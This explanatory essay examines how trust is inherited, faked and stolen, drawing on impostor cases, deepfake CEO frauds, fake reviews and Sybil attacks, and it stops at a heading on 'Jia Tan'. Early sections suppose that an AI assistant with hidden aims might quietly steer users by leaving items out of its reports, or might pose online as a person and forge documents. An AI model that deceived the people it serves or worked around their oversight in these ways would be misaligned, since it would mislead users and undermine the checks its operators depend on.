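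Chatbots and search engines also stand between readers and web publishers. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because people may ask different things in the searches that produce them. But most of these readers evidently stopped at what the search engine had given them.

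Like one of Burt's brokers, an AI service can receive information from both sides, and for many users it also selects what information they see. The effect on each person may be tiny, but if a million people ask a chatbot to compare two mortgage lenders and its wording sways 2% of them toward one, that lender gains 20,000 customers. No user could notice this from their own conversation.

Users may not notice bad advice either. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) discusses experts whose clients cannot easily tell, even afterwards, whether the advice was good. Such an expert may be tempted to say what the client expects to hear. An AI service that did this could keep its reputation, and people could keep getting information through it, even though it informed them badly, so its popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

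The position is valuable, but the AI probably doesn't benefit from it most. An assistant normally cannot see what it told other users, whereas the company behind it can often study conversations from all users. The company can also decide which publishers to pay or feature. In Emerson's terms, a small website depends heavily on a search engine for its readers, while the search engine depends very little on the website. Readers are better placed than the website because they can try another service in a few seconds, although most have little reason to.

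### What the lender of trust can take back

The maker or platform whose reputation an AI system inherits can usually withdraw the system too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people had become fond of, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users' attachment influenced OpenAI, which is evidence that affection for an AI can have practical effects, but it kept the model available for only about six more months.

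Employers can likewise cancel their subscription to an AI assistant or reduce its permissions. Diella is in a weaker position than Xu's colonial governors, who also depended on a minister but had the legal authority to sign documents.

Inherited trust is also limited to what people trusted the company for. An accountant who gives an assistant the payroll file trusts it to add correctly. If it recommended doubling one manager's salary, she would want to know who had approved the raise. Emerson's university dean faced the same limit with the lecturer and the dirty car. So a system that revealed hidden aims could not rely on its maker's customers to help pursue them.

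The assistant might not have to announce anything, though. Suppose the accountant asks it which payments look unusual and checks only the ones it lists. The payments it leaves out go through, and she hasn't obeyed any instruction from it. Similarly, an assistant that drafts a minister's letters can affect what the minister's colleagues do, because they think they are following the minister's wishes. The minister can prevent this by reading the letters carefully, but then the assistant saves less time.

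For now, most of the power that comes with inherited trust seems to belong to the organisations it is inherited from. Rama controls Diella, and OpenAI decided how long GPT-4o would stay available. Emerson's rule implies that, between a developer and an institution that uses its model, the one that could more easily replace the other has more power. An employer whose records and procedures all run through the model is in a weak position, and may also fail to notice when the developer changes how it behaves.

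The AI's own share of the power comes from the choices that nobody checks. If it makes them as its developer intended, they mostly add to the developer's power. But if it has acquired other aims without anybody noticing, the customers are in much the same position as Tadelis's clients, who keep trusting a name after its owner has changed. The AI would have gained access to their files in a morning with no personal history, which is a serious problem for the claim that it has no adequate substitute for one. It would still have to keep looking like the product the company had promised, because the company could withdraw that access just as quickly.

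## How impostors gained elite trust without real histories

An AI assistant can gain access to a company's files through its maker's reputation. Some people without such backing have gained as much access by inventing a past. An impostor may use a false name, or keep their own and falsify their company's record.

Courts and journalists have documented the five cases below in detail. Wilhelm Voigt was a German shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison. Christian Gerhartsreiter, also German, lived in America for almost two decades as "Clark Rockefeller". Anna Sorokin posed in New York as an heiress called Anna Delvey. Elizabeth Holmes ran Theranos, a blood-testing company, and Charlie Javice ran Frank, which helped students apply for financial aid.

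| Impostor | Time to major trust | What was real | Who vouched | What exposed the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voigt | An afternoon | The soldiers | The soldiers, by obeying | A former cellmate's tip |
| Gerhartsreiter | 7 years from arrival to jobs in finance; under 2 years in Boston to a club directorship | His wife's income | Churchgoers and club members | A private investigator, then fingerprints |
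| Sorokin | About 3 years from her first society parties to a $100,000 overdraft | Her acquaintances and some cash | A partner at a law firm | A lender's background checks, then unpaid bills |
| Holmes | About 11 years from founding to the largest investments | A device that ran a few tests | Her board and a director's lawyer | Reporters and a federal inspection |
| Javice | About 4 years from founding to sale | About 300,000 customers | A data company that counted rows | Bounced emails |

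### Looking the part

In October 1906, Voigt assembled a Prussian captain's uniform from second-hand shops, stopped some soldiers in Berlin and ordered them to follow him. They were expected to obey captains, even ones they had never met. He took about ten of them by train to Köpenick, then a separate town, where he arrested the mayor and left with several thousand marks from the town treasury. The mayor might have questioned him if he had come alone, but the armed soldiers with him plainly took him for an officer. The police caught Voigt ten days later, after a former cellmate recognised the plan.

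Gerhartsreiter wanted a place in high society, which took longer to get. He came to Connecticut as an exchange student in 1978. According to the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Gerhartsreiter* (2015), he held several jobs in Connecticut and New York between 1985 and 1988 as "Christopher Crowe", including one at a Wall Street investment firm. He began using the Rockefeller name in 1989.

Boston magazine's *A Most Proper Con* reports that he then joined a Manhattan church whose congregation included the socialite Brooke Astor. Newsday reports that one or two prominent members soon invited him into their private clubs, and that he added others through cheap reciprocal memberships. The Washington Times (2011) describes his prep-school accent and dark glasses like Nelson Rockefeller's, and reports that many people thought they saw a family resemblance. He moved to Boston in September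 2006 and became one of ten directors of the Algonquin Club, a post he gave up in spring 2008. A resident of his neighbourhood told Boston magazine that in social climbing "other people do the work for you".

His wife, Sandra Boss, was a management consultant who reportedly earned close to $1 million a year. According to the Suffolk County District Attorney, she was the family's only earner, so he had a rich man's house and habits without any money of his own. Neighbours who had thought him odd changed their minds when they saw him carrying the couple's daughter home from the school bus on his shoulders.

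Sorokin relied more on spending. Pressler's *Maybe She Had So Much Money She Just Lost Track of It* traces her social career to 2013, when she was an intern at a fashionable Paris magazine and began appearing at the right parties. In New York, she tipped hotel staff $100 at a time. Her father had been a truck driver, but one friend was sure he was a diplomat, another was sure he was an oil magnate, and an acquaintance had heard that the family dealt in antiques. When she failed to repay a museum founder two or three thousand dollars for a trip to Venice, he more or less forgot about it, since rich people can be careless about small sums.

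### Endorsements that rested on other endorsements

More of Holmes's story was real. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld her fraud convictions, says she founded Theranos in 2003 and that the company developed a blood-testing device. But Theranos ran only 12 kinds of test on the device and used other manufacturers' machines for the rest. She still raised nearly $1 billion, and Fortune (2025) notes that she used an eminent board, including the former defence secretary James Mattis, to attract investors.

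Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was on the board of Elizabeth Holmes's company, Theranos. He asked his estate lawyer, Daniel Mosley, to look into the company. Mosley wrote him an enthusiastic memo and in 2014 introduced Holmes to three families who were his clients. The Waltons then invested $150 million, and the Coxes and the DeVoses $100 million each, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Iyengar's *What we learned this week in the trial of Elizabeth Holmes* puts the total Mosley helped raise at more than $400 million. Another investor, Chris Lucas, put in over $6 million after an introduction from his uncle, who chaired the board, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

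Mosley invested almost $6 million of his own money. This showed only that he believed in Theranos, and he had little way of knowing whether it worked. He had asked for audited accounts and never received them. He read a great deal, but Holmes supplied much of it, including favourable reports that bore the logos of drug companies. Holmes admitted that she had added the logos herself. Pfizer, one of the companies, had had no meaningful business with Theranos since 2008.

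A chain like this can look much safer than it is. Suppose five investors consider the same fraudulent company, and each has an even chance of discovering the fraud by checking independently. If all five check, they all miss the fraud only once in 32 times, but if the first one checks and the others rely on the result, they miss it half the time. Yet the fifth investor sees four respectable names on the list and probably feels safer than the first one did.

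Sorokin's chain of introductions was shorter. A wealthy Citibank client introduced her to one of the bank's managing directors at a Fourth of July party, according to testimony reported by Artnet News. Pressler reports that a partner at Gibson Dunn, a large law firm, put Sorokin in touch with lenders and told one by email that her personal assets were "quite substantial". The firm had asked her to confirm on its new-client form that she could pay.

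### Checks that went through the impostor

Most of the victims checked something, but often by asking the impostor for documents. When City National Bank asked for Sorokin's Swiss bank statements, it received a list of figures from "Peter W. Hennecke", who wrote from an AOL address. Sorokin said he was the head of her family office. He seems to have been fictional, and his telephone number belonged to a disposable phone from a supermarket.

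*Statement of Facts* (Supreme Court of the State of New York, 2019) gives the prosecution's account. Sorokin asked City National for a loan of about $22 million on 21 November 2016. She then applied to another lender, Fortress, which wanted $100,000 towards the cost of investigating her. On 11 January 2017, she persuaded City National to let her overdraw her account by that amount, and the money went towards Fortress's enquiries. Pressler says City National had already refused her the larger loan in December.

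Javice got round a more serious check. She told JPMorgan that her startup, Frank, had 4.25 million users, when it had about 300,000. When the bank asked for proof, she asked Frank's director of engineering to generate a false list of customers, according to *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The director refused, so she hired an outside data scientist, who did it for $18,000. An independent data company that both sides had agreed on then correctly told the bank that the list had more than 4.25 million rows, but it had only counted the entries, and nobody had contacted the students. JPMorgan bought Frank for $175 million in 2021 and gave Javice a job.

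### The cost of asking

Lisa Peterson, who helped manage the DeVos family's money, testified that Holmes said she was choosing only five or six families as investors. Bloomberg (2021) reports that the DeVoses visited Theranos for four or five hours. One of them had her blood tested there and, Peterson thought, never got the results. The family had talked about investing $50 million, but doubled the amount after Holmes mentioned that other families were putting in $100 million.

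Peterson also admitted that she feared missing out. In testimony quoted by Bloomberg, she said that asking too many questions about Theranos's partnership with the pharmacy chain Walgreens might have meant "we wouldn't be invited back to invest". She denied failing to do her homework.

An investor's reluctance to ask for proof can be reasonable, given what she believes. If she is about to put $10 million into a company and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a fraud, a check that would certainly reveal the fraud is worth $1 million to her. If asking for it carries a 10% risk of losing her place in a deal that she expects to earn $5 million, asking costs her at most $500,000, so she should ask. But if a famous board has lowered her suspicion to 2%, the check is worth only $200,000 and she is better off keeping quiet. The board's endorsement therefore makes fraud harder to discover, because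 investors who think it unlikely have less reason to check.

In social life, there may be no profit at stake, but asking for proof of identity can be rude. Few people would ask a fellow club member to prove that he is a Rockefeller. When friends caught Gerhartsreiter in a lie, they tended to think he was eccentric but good-hearted. The soldiers who met Voigt could have got into trouble for demanding a captain's papers.

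Embarrassment also protects impostors afterwards. An acquaintance of Sorokin's gave Pressler the names of several people who had reportedly lost money to Sorokin but were too ashamed to come forward. If victims stay silent, rather than warning others as the Maghribi traders did, the next person to meet the impostor will hear only from people who still believe the story.

### What the successful checks had in common

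The checks that worked used information the impostor had not supplied. Fortress noticed that Sorokin claimed to have been born in Germany, while an identity card gave her birthplace as Russia. When it then pressed for a meeting with her Swiss banker, she withdrew her application. JPMorgan sent marketing emails to 400,000 of Frank's supposed customers, and about 70% bounced (Fortune, 2025). Theranos began to collapse in late 2015, when reporters described problems in its laboratory and federal inspectors arrived unannounced. The inspectors found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

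Gerhartsreiter lasted longest, partly because he avoided official records. His partners held the leases and credit card accounts in their names, and he stopped flying when airlines began asking for identification. He had reason to hide because he had murdered his landlady's son in California in 1985. A police officer who looked him up in a database that year found his real surname listed beside his alias, but nobody in his later clubs would have had access to that database. Boss filed for divorce in 2007, and her private investigator could find no trace of him before 1993. He accepted $800,000 and gave up custody of their daughter rather than prove who he was. The authorities identified him from his fingerprints in 2008, after he abducted his daughter.

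His standing got him dinner invitations and a club directorship, but it was useless for anything that required a birth certificate. Sorokin had a similar problem. Rich people accepted her as one of them, but she sought well over $20 million for a building from each of two lenders and got neither loan. Prosecutors put the total loss at about $275,000, and Courthouse News reports that the jury acquitted her on two counts, including the attempted theft of more than $1 million from City National.

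### Madoff, who had a real history

Bernard Madoff had a real career. He founded his securities firm in 1960, built it into an important and legitimate trading business, and served as chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. He also secretly ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had received several detailed warnings. Its staff investigated him but never got an outside party to confirm that he had made the trades.

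So even if the other five had had genuine histories, their victims would not have been protected. Madoff's record was good evidence that he could run a trading firm, but it also discouraged people from checking whether his investment business was honest. Clients who received steady payments for years seemed to have personal experience of his reliability, the kind of information Granovetter ranked highest, but the payments would have looked the same whether or not he was trading.

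Many of Bernard Madoff's victims were Jewish, as he was, and had heard of him through friends, charities or country clubs. Fraud that spreads through a community whose members trust one another is called affinity fraud. Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire studied 376 Ponzi schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012, and found that schemes tended to take more money when the organiser and victims had this kind of link. Until someone discovers the fraud, mutual acquaintances recommend the organiser instead of warning people about him.

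Some of the damage falls on honest people. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker found that after Madoff's arrest, people in communities more exposed to the fraud withdrew money from investment advisers who had nothing to do with him and put more into banks. Advisers who also helped clients with financial planning, which probably involved more personal contact, lost less.

### The impostors nobody has heard of

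Famous cases are a poor guide to how often imposture works. They leave out people who were turned away at the door of a club and never appeared in a court record, which makes imposture look easier than it is. Impostors who kept up the pretence for life are also missing, so exposure looks more likely than it is. The only relevant estimate of how much deception goes undetected concerns corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied American public companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and whose books therefore got extra scrutiny. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The rate for individuals with invented pasts may be higher or lower.

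Some of the best-known impostor stories are untrue. Frank Abagnale became famous for claiming that he had passed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer before he was 21, and Steven Spielberg made a film about it. Records collected by the writer Alan Logan show that Abagnale spent much of that period in a New York prison. Reporters raised doubts in 1978, but he went on to a long career as a speaker on fraud, with audiences who trusted him because of a criminal record that was largely invented.

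### What required a body

Several of these advantages would be hard for an AI to reproduce because they depended on physical presence. Voigt needed a body to wear the uniform. Gerhartsreiter's accent, glasses and devotion to his daughter persuaded people who met him week after week, and Sorokin handed over cash in person. Even Holmes, who had plenty of documents, gave the DeVoses a tour and a blood test.

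Other parts of the same frauds were text and data. Hennecke existed only in emails and perhaps on the telephone. Sorokin sent her creditors forged confirmations of bank transfers, Holmes put other companies' logos on reports without permission, and Javice bought a list of invented students. A language model could produce all of these quickly and cheaply. But the documents mostly went to people who had already met the impostor or had an introduction from someone who had, and it is unclear how persuasive they would have been otherwise. Javice's fraud came closest to relying on data alone, but she also had a real company with staff.

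Having a body was sometimes a disadvantage for impostors. Gerhartsreiter could be identified by his fingerprints, and he once fled from a society photographer at a party. An AI posing as a person online would have no fingerprints and could not be photographed, but it would struggle if asked to arrange a meeting with its banker in Switzerland, the request that ended Sorokin's dealings with Fortress. An AI that admitted to being one could not claim a childhood among the Rockefellers, but it could still exaggerate its past work, as Javice exaggerated her number of customers.

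Nearly all of these impostors also borrowed standing from other people, so their cases are weak evidence that an AI could gain trust without doing the same. Voigt relied on his soldiers, Gerhartsreiter on his wife's salary, and Holmes on a former secretary of state whose lawyer knew the Waltons.

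## How impersonation exploits trust that someone else earned

Impersonation means posing as a real person or organization that the victim already trusts. An impersonator uses someone else's real history, whereas an impostor has to get people to accept an invented one. Gerhartsreiter needed years to establish himself as Clark Rockefeller. If he had phoned a bank in the voice of a real client, he could have started with whatever trust the bank already had in that client. Voigt was partly an impersonator and partly an impostor, since he claimed the authority of the Prussian army but not the name of any particular captain.

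The victim's trust may be reasonable. An accountant who has worked for the same chief executive for ten years has good grounds for acting on an urgent request from her, and is wrong only about who is asking. The chief executive's good record helps the impersonator, because people check less when someone has never let them down. In economists' models, cheating damages the cheat's own reputation, but here any damage falls on the person whose name the impersonator used.

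### From recognition to payment

These frauds tend to follow the same course. The victim recognises a name, voice or face and hears a request that such a person might plausibly make. The caller gives a reason for haste and secrecy, and the victim acts before speaking to anyone who would know the request was false. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, calls this pressure "decision compression", meaning that the caller deliberately shortens the time the victim has to check. He argues that companies should protect the decision to pay rather than rely on staff to spot a fake. His model of these frauds is still untested, and he has applied it to only one case.

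In the best-known case, in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the thieves HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the company.

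The police said the thieves had used video and audio of the real executives from YouTube. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), they had recorded the fake videos in advance, and nobody on the call interacted with the employee. A single question from the employee might have exposed them, but he could see several colleagues who apparently accepted the request, and Ashraf suggests that interrupting them to check their identities would have seemed unprofessional.

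### What the FBI's figures show

Most impersonation of this kind is less elaborate. In business email compromise, criminals hack or imitate the email account of an executive, lawyer or supplier and persuade someone to send a payment to the wrong place. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
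| Business email compromise: complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation: complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Government impersonation: losses | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |

Only 135 of the 2025 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, or about 1% of the total. For government impersonation, 260 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $7 million, again about 1%. These shares are almost certainly too low because, as PPC Land explains, the FBI applied the AI label only if the person complaining had mentioned AI, and victims who never noticed that a voice was cloned could not mention it.

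Losses from business email compromise rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while voice cloning became much better and cheaper. An ordinary email sent under the right name was probably persuasive enough for most of these thefts. Government impersonation grew quickly, but the figures don't show how much of that was due to AI.

### Ministers, bankers and their lawyers

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impersonator contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed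 and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

The Decoder reports that online services can clone a public figure's voice from 15 to 20 seconds of audio. The impersonator got messages to three foreign ministers, which would be hard for most strangers, but there is no sign that any of them did anything in response.

The thieves who targeted Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, were far more successful. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. The thieves then phoned him to confirm the request, using the cloned voice of a senior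 partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million left the bank. The authorities recovered roughly €53 million, but about €36 million is still missing. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

In the Fideuram case, the lawyer's call added no evidence because the same people were behind both the request and the call confirming it, though the call must have seemed like an independent check. Kissinger's lawyer, by contrast, was a real person who had formed his own opinion of Theranos when he recommended it.

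American prosecutors allege the same pairing of fake executive and fake lawyer in an indictment they announced in November 2026. They accuse three men of targeting thousands of companies and taking about $129 million over more than a year and a half, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists reported losses of $4.6 million to $11.5 million each for four of the victims, including a Missouri hospital system and a Florida pet food company. No court has convicted any of the three men on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations.

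In Singapore, thieves exploited a businessman's trust in the government. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet and invited him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. A fake Zoom call then appeared to show Wong and other officials. The businessman thought the meeting was about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and the thieves asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement. He lost more than S$4.9 million, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026).

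### How well people detect a fake

Ashraf cites a meta-analysis in which people told real from fake media correctly about 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The meta-analysis pools many kinds of material, and the fakes in older studies were worse than today's. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested voices and reported in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI about 60% of the time. Listeners in a laboratory know that some voices may be fake, while an accountant at work usually isn't thinking about it.

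Even a correct suspicion is hard to act on. Suppose one urgent call in 1,000 is fake, and an accountant correctly judges 55.5% of real calls and 55.5% of fake ones. Out of 100,000 calls, she will suspect about 56 of the 100 fakes, but also about 44,500 real ones. A call she suspects therefore has a 1 in 800 chance of being fake, only slightly higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for any call. She would be right to give her suspicion very little weight, much as the Arup employee dismissed his doubts, but she still couldn't conclude that the call was safe.

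### Calling back, and other limits

The accountant can call the real chief executive, who knows whether she has just asked for $5 million. Gerhartsreiter's friends could not check his story this way, because no real Clark Rockefeller existed to deny it.

Suppose calling back costs the company $10 of the accountant's time and always exposes a fake. The average loss per complaint of business email compromise in 2025 was about $123,000, so calling back is worthwhile if more than one such request in 12,300 is fraudulent. But she may worry about the consequences of asking, as the DeVos family's adviser did with Theranos. If avoiding them is worth $5,000 to her, the call seems worthwhile only when at least one request in 25 is fraudulent. Thieves may also prepare for her questions. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes a handwritten script from the $129 million case with an answer for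 any employee who asked whether colleagues had signed the confidentiality agreement. The fake lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

Large requests also attract checks by people who never spoke to the caller. Brinsa reports that the same alleged scheme sought about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank, where an employee approved a transfer but the back office stopped it. Banks can sometimes stop a payment even after it has been sent. In 2025, the FBI tried to stop the transfer of $1.16 billion in 3,900 frauds of various kinds, and banks froze 58% of the money. A thief can avoid some of this by asking for less, but then has to deceive many more people to steal the same amount.

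An impersonator who is discovered usually loses all access. People sometimes forgave Sorokin an unpaid debt because they still thought she was an heiress, but an accountant who finds out that the caller was not her boss has no reason to take the next call. Other people also become more careful. The Decoder reports official advice not to trust messages from senior officials without verifying them. This reduces the power of the real officials, which came partly from getting quick responses to short messages.

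Ashraf predicts that as call-backs become routine, more thieves will try to intercept them and answer in a cloned voice. He offers no evidence that this has become common, and a thief would need control over the victim's phone line or list of numbers as well as a good imitation.

### Stolen names that hold down a job

An employer who hires a stranger has no known contact to call to check who the person is, which is one reason North Korea's remote workers can keep up an impersonation for so long. The FBI says that the North Korean government has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs by deception, and that their pay helps fund its weapons programme. Some have also used their access to copy confidential data and help other criminals. Complaints to the FBI led it to dozens of companies that had hired these workers.

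Many of these workers use the identities of real Americans. In July 2025, a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that workers connecting from abroad seemed to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, which looks like several months' pay.

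The workers got less from the stolen name than the impostors did at Fideuram, because nobody at the company knew its real owner. It gave them only a clean record and the right to work in America. Afterwards, they gained trust partly by doing the job. Colleagues who had received six months of sound code had real evidence that the person could program but, like Madoff's clients, no evidence about what else was going on. The trust was also attached to a name that its real owner could reclaim at any time, perhaps after getting a tax bill for wages they had never earned.

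An AI agent could do much of the same work, and it could attend a video interview using a synthetic face. The FBI already describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, and thinks these applicants usually want access to company networks. But the agent would still need someone like Chapman to receive the laptop.

### When one theft makes the next one easier

Most impersonation gives a thief a single transaction, or a short series under one pretext. Arup said that the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to MyJoyOnline. So when the employee stopped paying, the thieves had money but no further hold on the company. They were also limited to requests that a chief financial officer might make. They could, however, use the €36 million to buy other kinds of power.

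An impersonator can exploit the trust someone else has earned by stealing the means to pose as them. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that elected officials and business executives had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The impersonator seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, though the calls did not come from her number. A contact list shows an impersonator whom to approach. A hacked email account is more useful because it also contains old conversations and lets the impersonator send messages from the right address.

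Whether a chain of account thefts grows depends on how many new accounts each stolen one leads to before somebody discovers it. Suppose each account has 50 useful contacts that no other account shares. If the thief succeeds with 1% of them, each stolen account leads to 0.5 more on average, and the chain dies out after about two accounts in total. If he succeeds with 3%, each leads to 1.5 more, and the tenth round alone adds nearly 60. A slightly better imitation, or software that sends all 50 contacts a personal message within a minute, could therefore have a very large effect.

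Real contacts overlap, however, and people who know one another can pass on a warning. Thieves also get caught by reusing what they have stolen. In March 2025, the FBI had banks freeze an account that was receiving money from several victims of fraud. The thieves had told the account's owner, also a victim, to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

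## Fake accounts, fake reviews and manufactured reputation

Inventing a crowd is often easier than impersonating a real person whom the victim already trusts. People who know nothing about a seller or a piece of software tend to look at how many others have approved of it, and one person with enough accounts can supply that approval. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to sway a system that counts identities. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

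Suppose 100 people vote online on whether a builder is reliable, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. The builder could spend perhaps an hour opening 21 fake accounts and voting yes from each, and he would win by 61 to 60 without changing anyone's mind.

### Why a network cannot count people by itself

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur concluded that a large computer network cannot in practice prevent one participant from posing as many unless a central authority checks who everyone is.

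Two strangers on a network can prove that they are different people only by doing something that one person could not do alone. The network might give every new account a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve. Someone with one laptop could then open only one account in that minute, but someone who rents a machine 21 times as powerful could open 21. The network also has to send out all the puzzles at the same moment. If accounts can join at different times, one laptop is enough to open many of them, because it can solve the puzzles one after another.

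Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake accounts either. Suppose a network accepts anyone whom three members vouch for. Once the person creating the fake accounts has three, those three can vouch for as many more as he likes. He can also exploit honest members who test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 of them, he can show a different identity to each group of three, and 33 false identities will each have three honest members vouching for them.

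More sophisticated formulas, such as those that give more weight to the opinions of people whom others rate highly, may not protect a reputation system from fake accounts. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studied what such formulas can achieve. According to the computer scientist Traupman's summary of the result, every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the names on the accounts would not change the scores.

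To see why, suppose the builder copies the whole network, inventing a double for every real member and having the doubles rate one another exactly as the real members do. The most respected member's double is then in an identical position, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. The builder now controls an account tied for the highest reputation on the site. This differs from using easily created pseudonyms to escape a bad record, because the cheat benefits from using many names at once rather than from changing names.

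### Links that honest people have to give

One defence against fake accounts is to give up symmetry and measure trust from a particular person's position. A user can start with the people she trusts, then add the people they trust, and count each other account only to the extent that this trust reaches it. Fake accounts can praise one another endlessly, but little trust will reach them because few honest people will have a link to any of them.

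Some systems limit how many votes can pass along each link of trust between accounts. In a simple version, each link can carry one vote, and a vote counts only if it can reach the user along a path of unused links. If the builder has 5,000 accounts but honest people have given them only three links, at most three of his votes can count. To be sure of winning, he would need at least 21 links from honest people, which are harder to get than fake accounts.

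This also shuts out some honest newcomers. If someone knows only one member, her vote has only one route into the network, and it isn't counted if other people's votes have already filled that route.

The defence fails where honest people readily accept links from strangers. In a study published in 2011, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 false Facebook accounts for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 people chosen more or less at random, and 976 (19%) accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 2,079 (59%) accepted. The mutual friend served as a kind of introduction, despite having only accepted a request, so each false link made the next one easier to get.

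Links are also weak protection if thieves can take over real accounts, if owners will sell access to them, or if a false identity earns its links by being pleasant or useful. Many of the volunteers who chatted for a week with a hidden AI would probably have accepted a friend request from it.

### Bought reviews and bought stars

Most shopping sites show customers' ratings to everyone, including readers with no connection to the reviewers. A seller may not need fake accounts to manipulate these ratings, because real customers will write false reviews for money.

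In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting in 2019 and 2020. A recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the money, sometimes adding a small commission. To Amazon, this looked like a purchase by a genuine customer.

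The products' ratings and number of reviews rose, but only briefly. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, especially for new products, which suggests that many buyers felt misled. The researchers concluded that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales considerably. They based this on the effects of a brief change in how Amazon policed reviews during the study, because sellers may also advertise more while they are buying reviews, and a rise in sales alone would not show that the reviews caused it.

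Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. Suppose a seller pays $500 for 20 reviews, which bring in three extra sales a day at a profit of $8 each. He recovers the $500 in three weeks, so he is making a profit long before Amazon deletes the reviews in the fourth month.

Programmers can also buy stars on GitHub, which users give to projects to bookmark or recommend them, and which others consider when choosing software. Hao He and colleagues, in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, or that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspicious stars on more than 18,000 projects, with a surge in 2024. This method will miss well-disguised fakes and may flag some innocent users.

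Most of the suspicious GitHub stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware or tried to steal passwords. Other projects seem to have bought stars to look popular. The bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and afterwards did the projects more harm than good. By early 2025, around nine in ten of the suspicious projects had disappeared from GitHub, but a much smaller share of the accounts had.

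A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling them, including AI-written reviews of experiences nobody had. A business can still reward customers for reviews, but not on condition that the reviews are positive. The rule also bans buying and selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes, and this ban might extend to GitHub stars. In December 2025, the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule.

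The maximum penalty is over $50,000 per violation, which would cancel out a gain of $25 per review even if the FTC punished only one fake review in 2,000. But most of the sellers in the Amazon study seem to have been in China, where the FTC would struggle to collect a fine.

A seller can manufacture a reputation within days, and it may last for weeks. That is long enough to sell products like phone chargers in large numbers, but a manufactured reputation is less useful to someone who needs one particular person's trust.

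### Two years as "Jia Tan"

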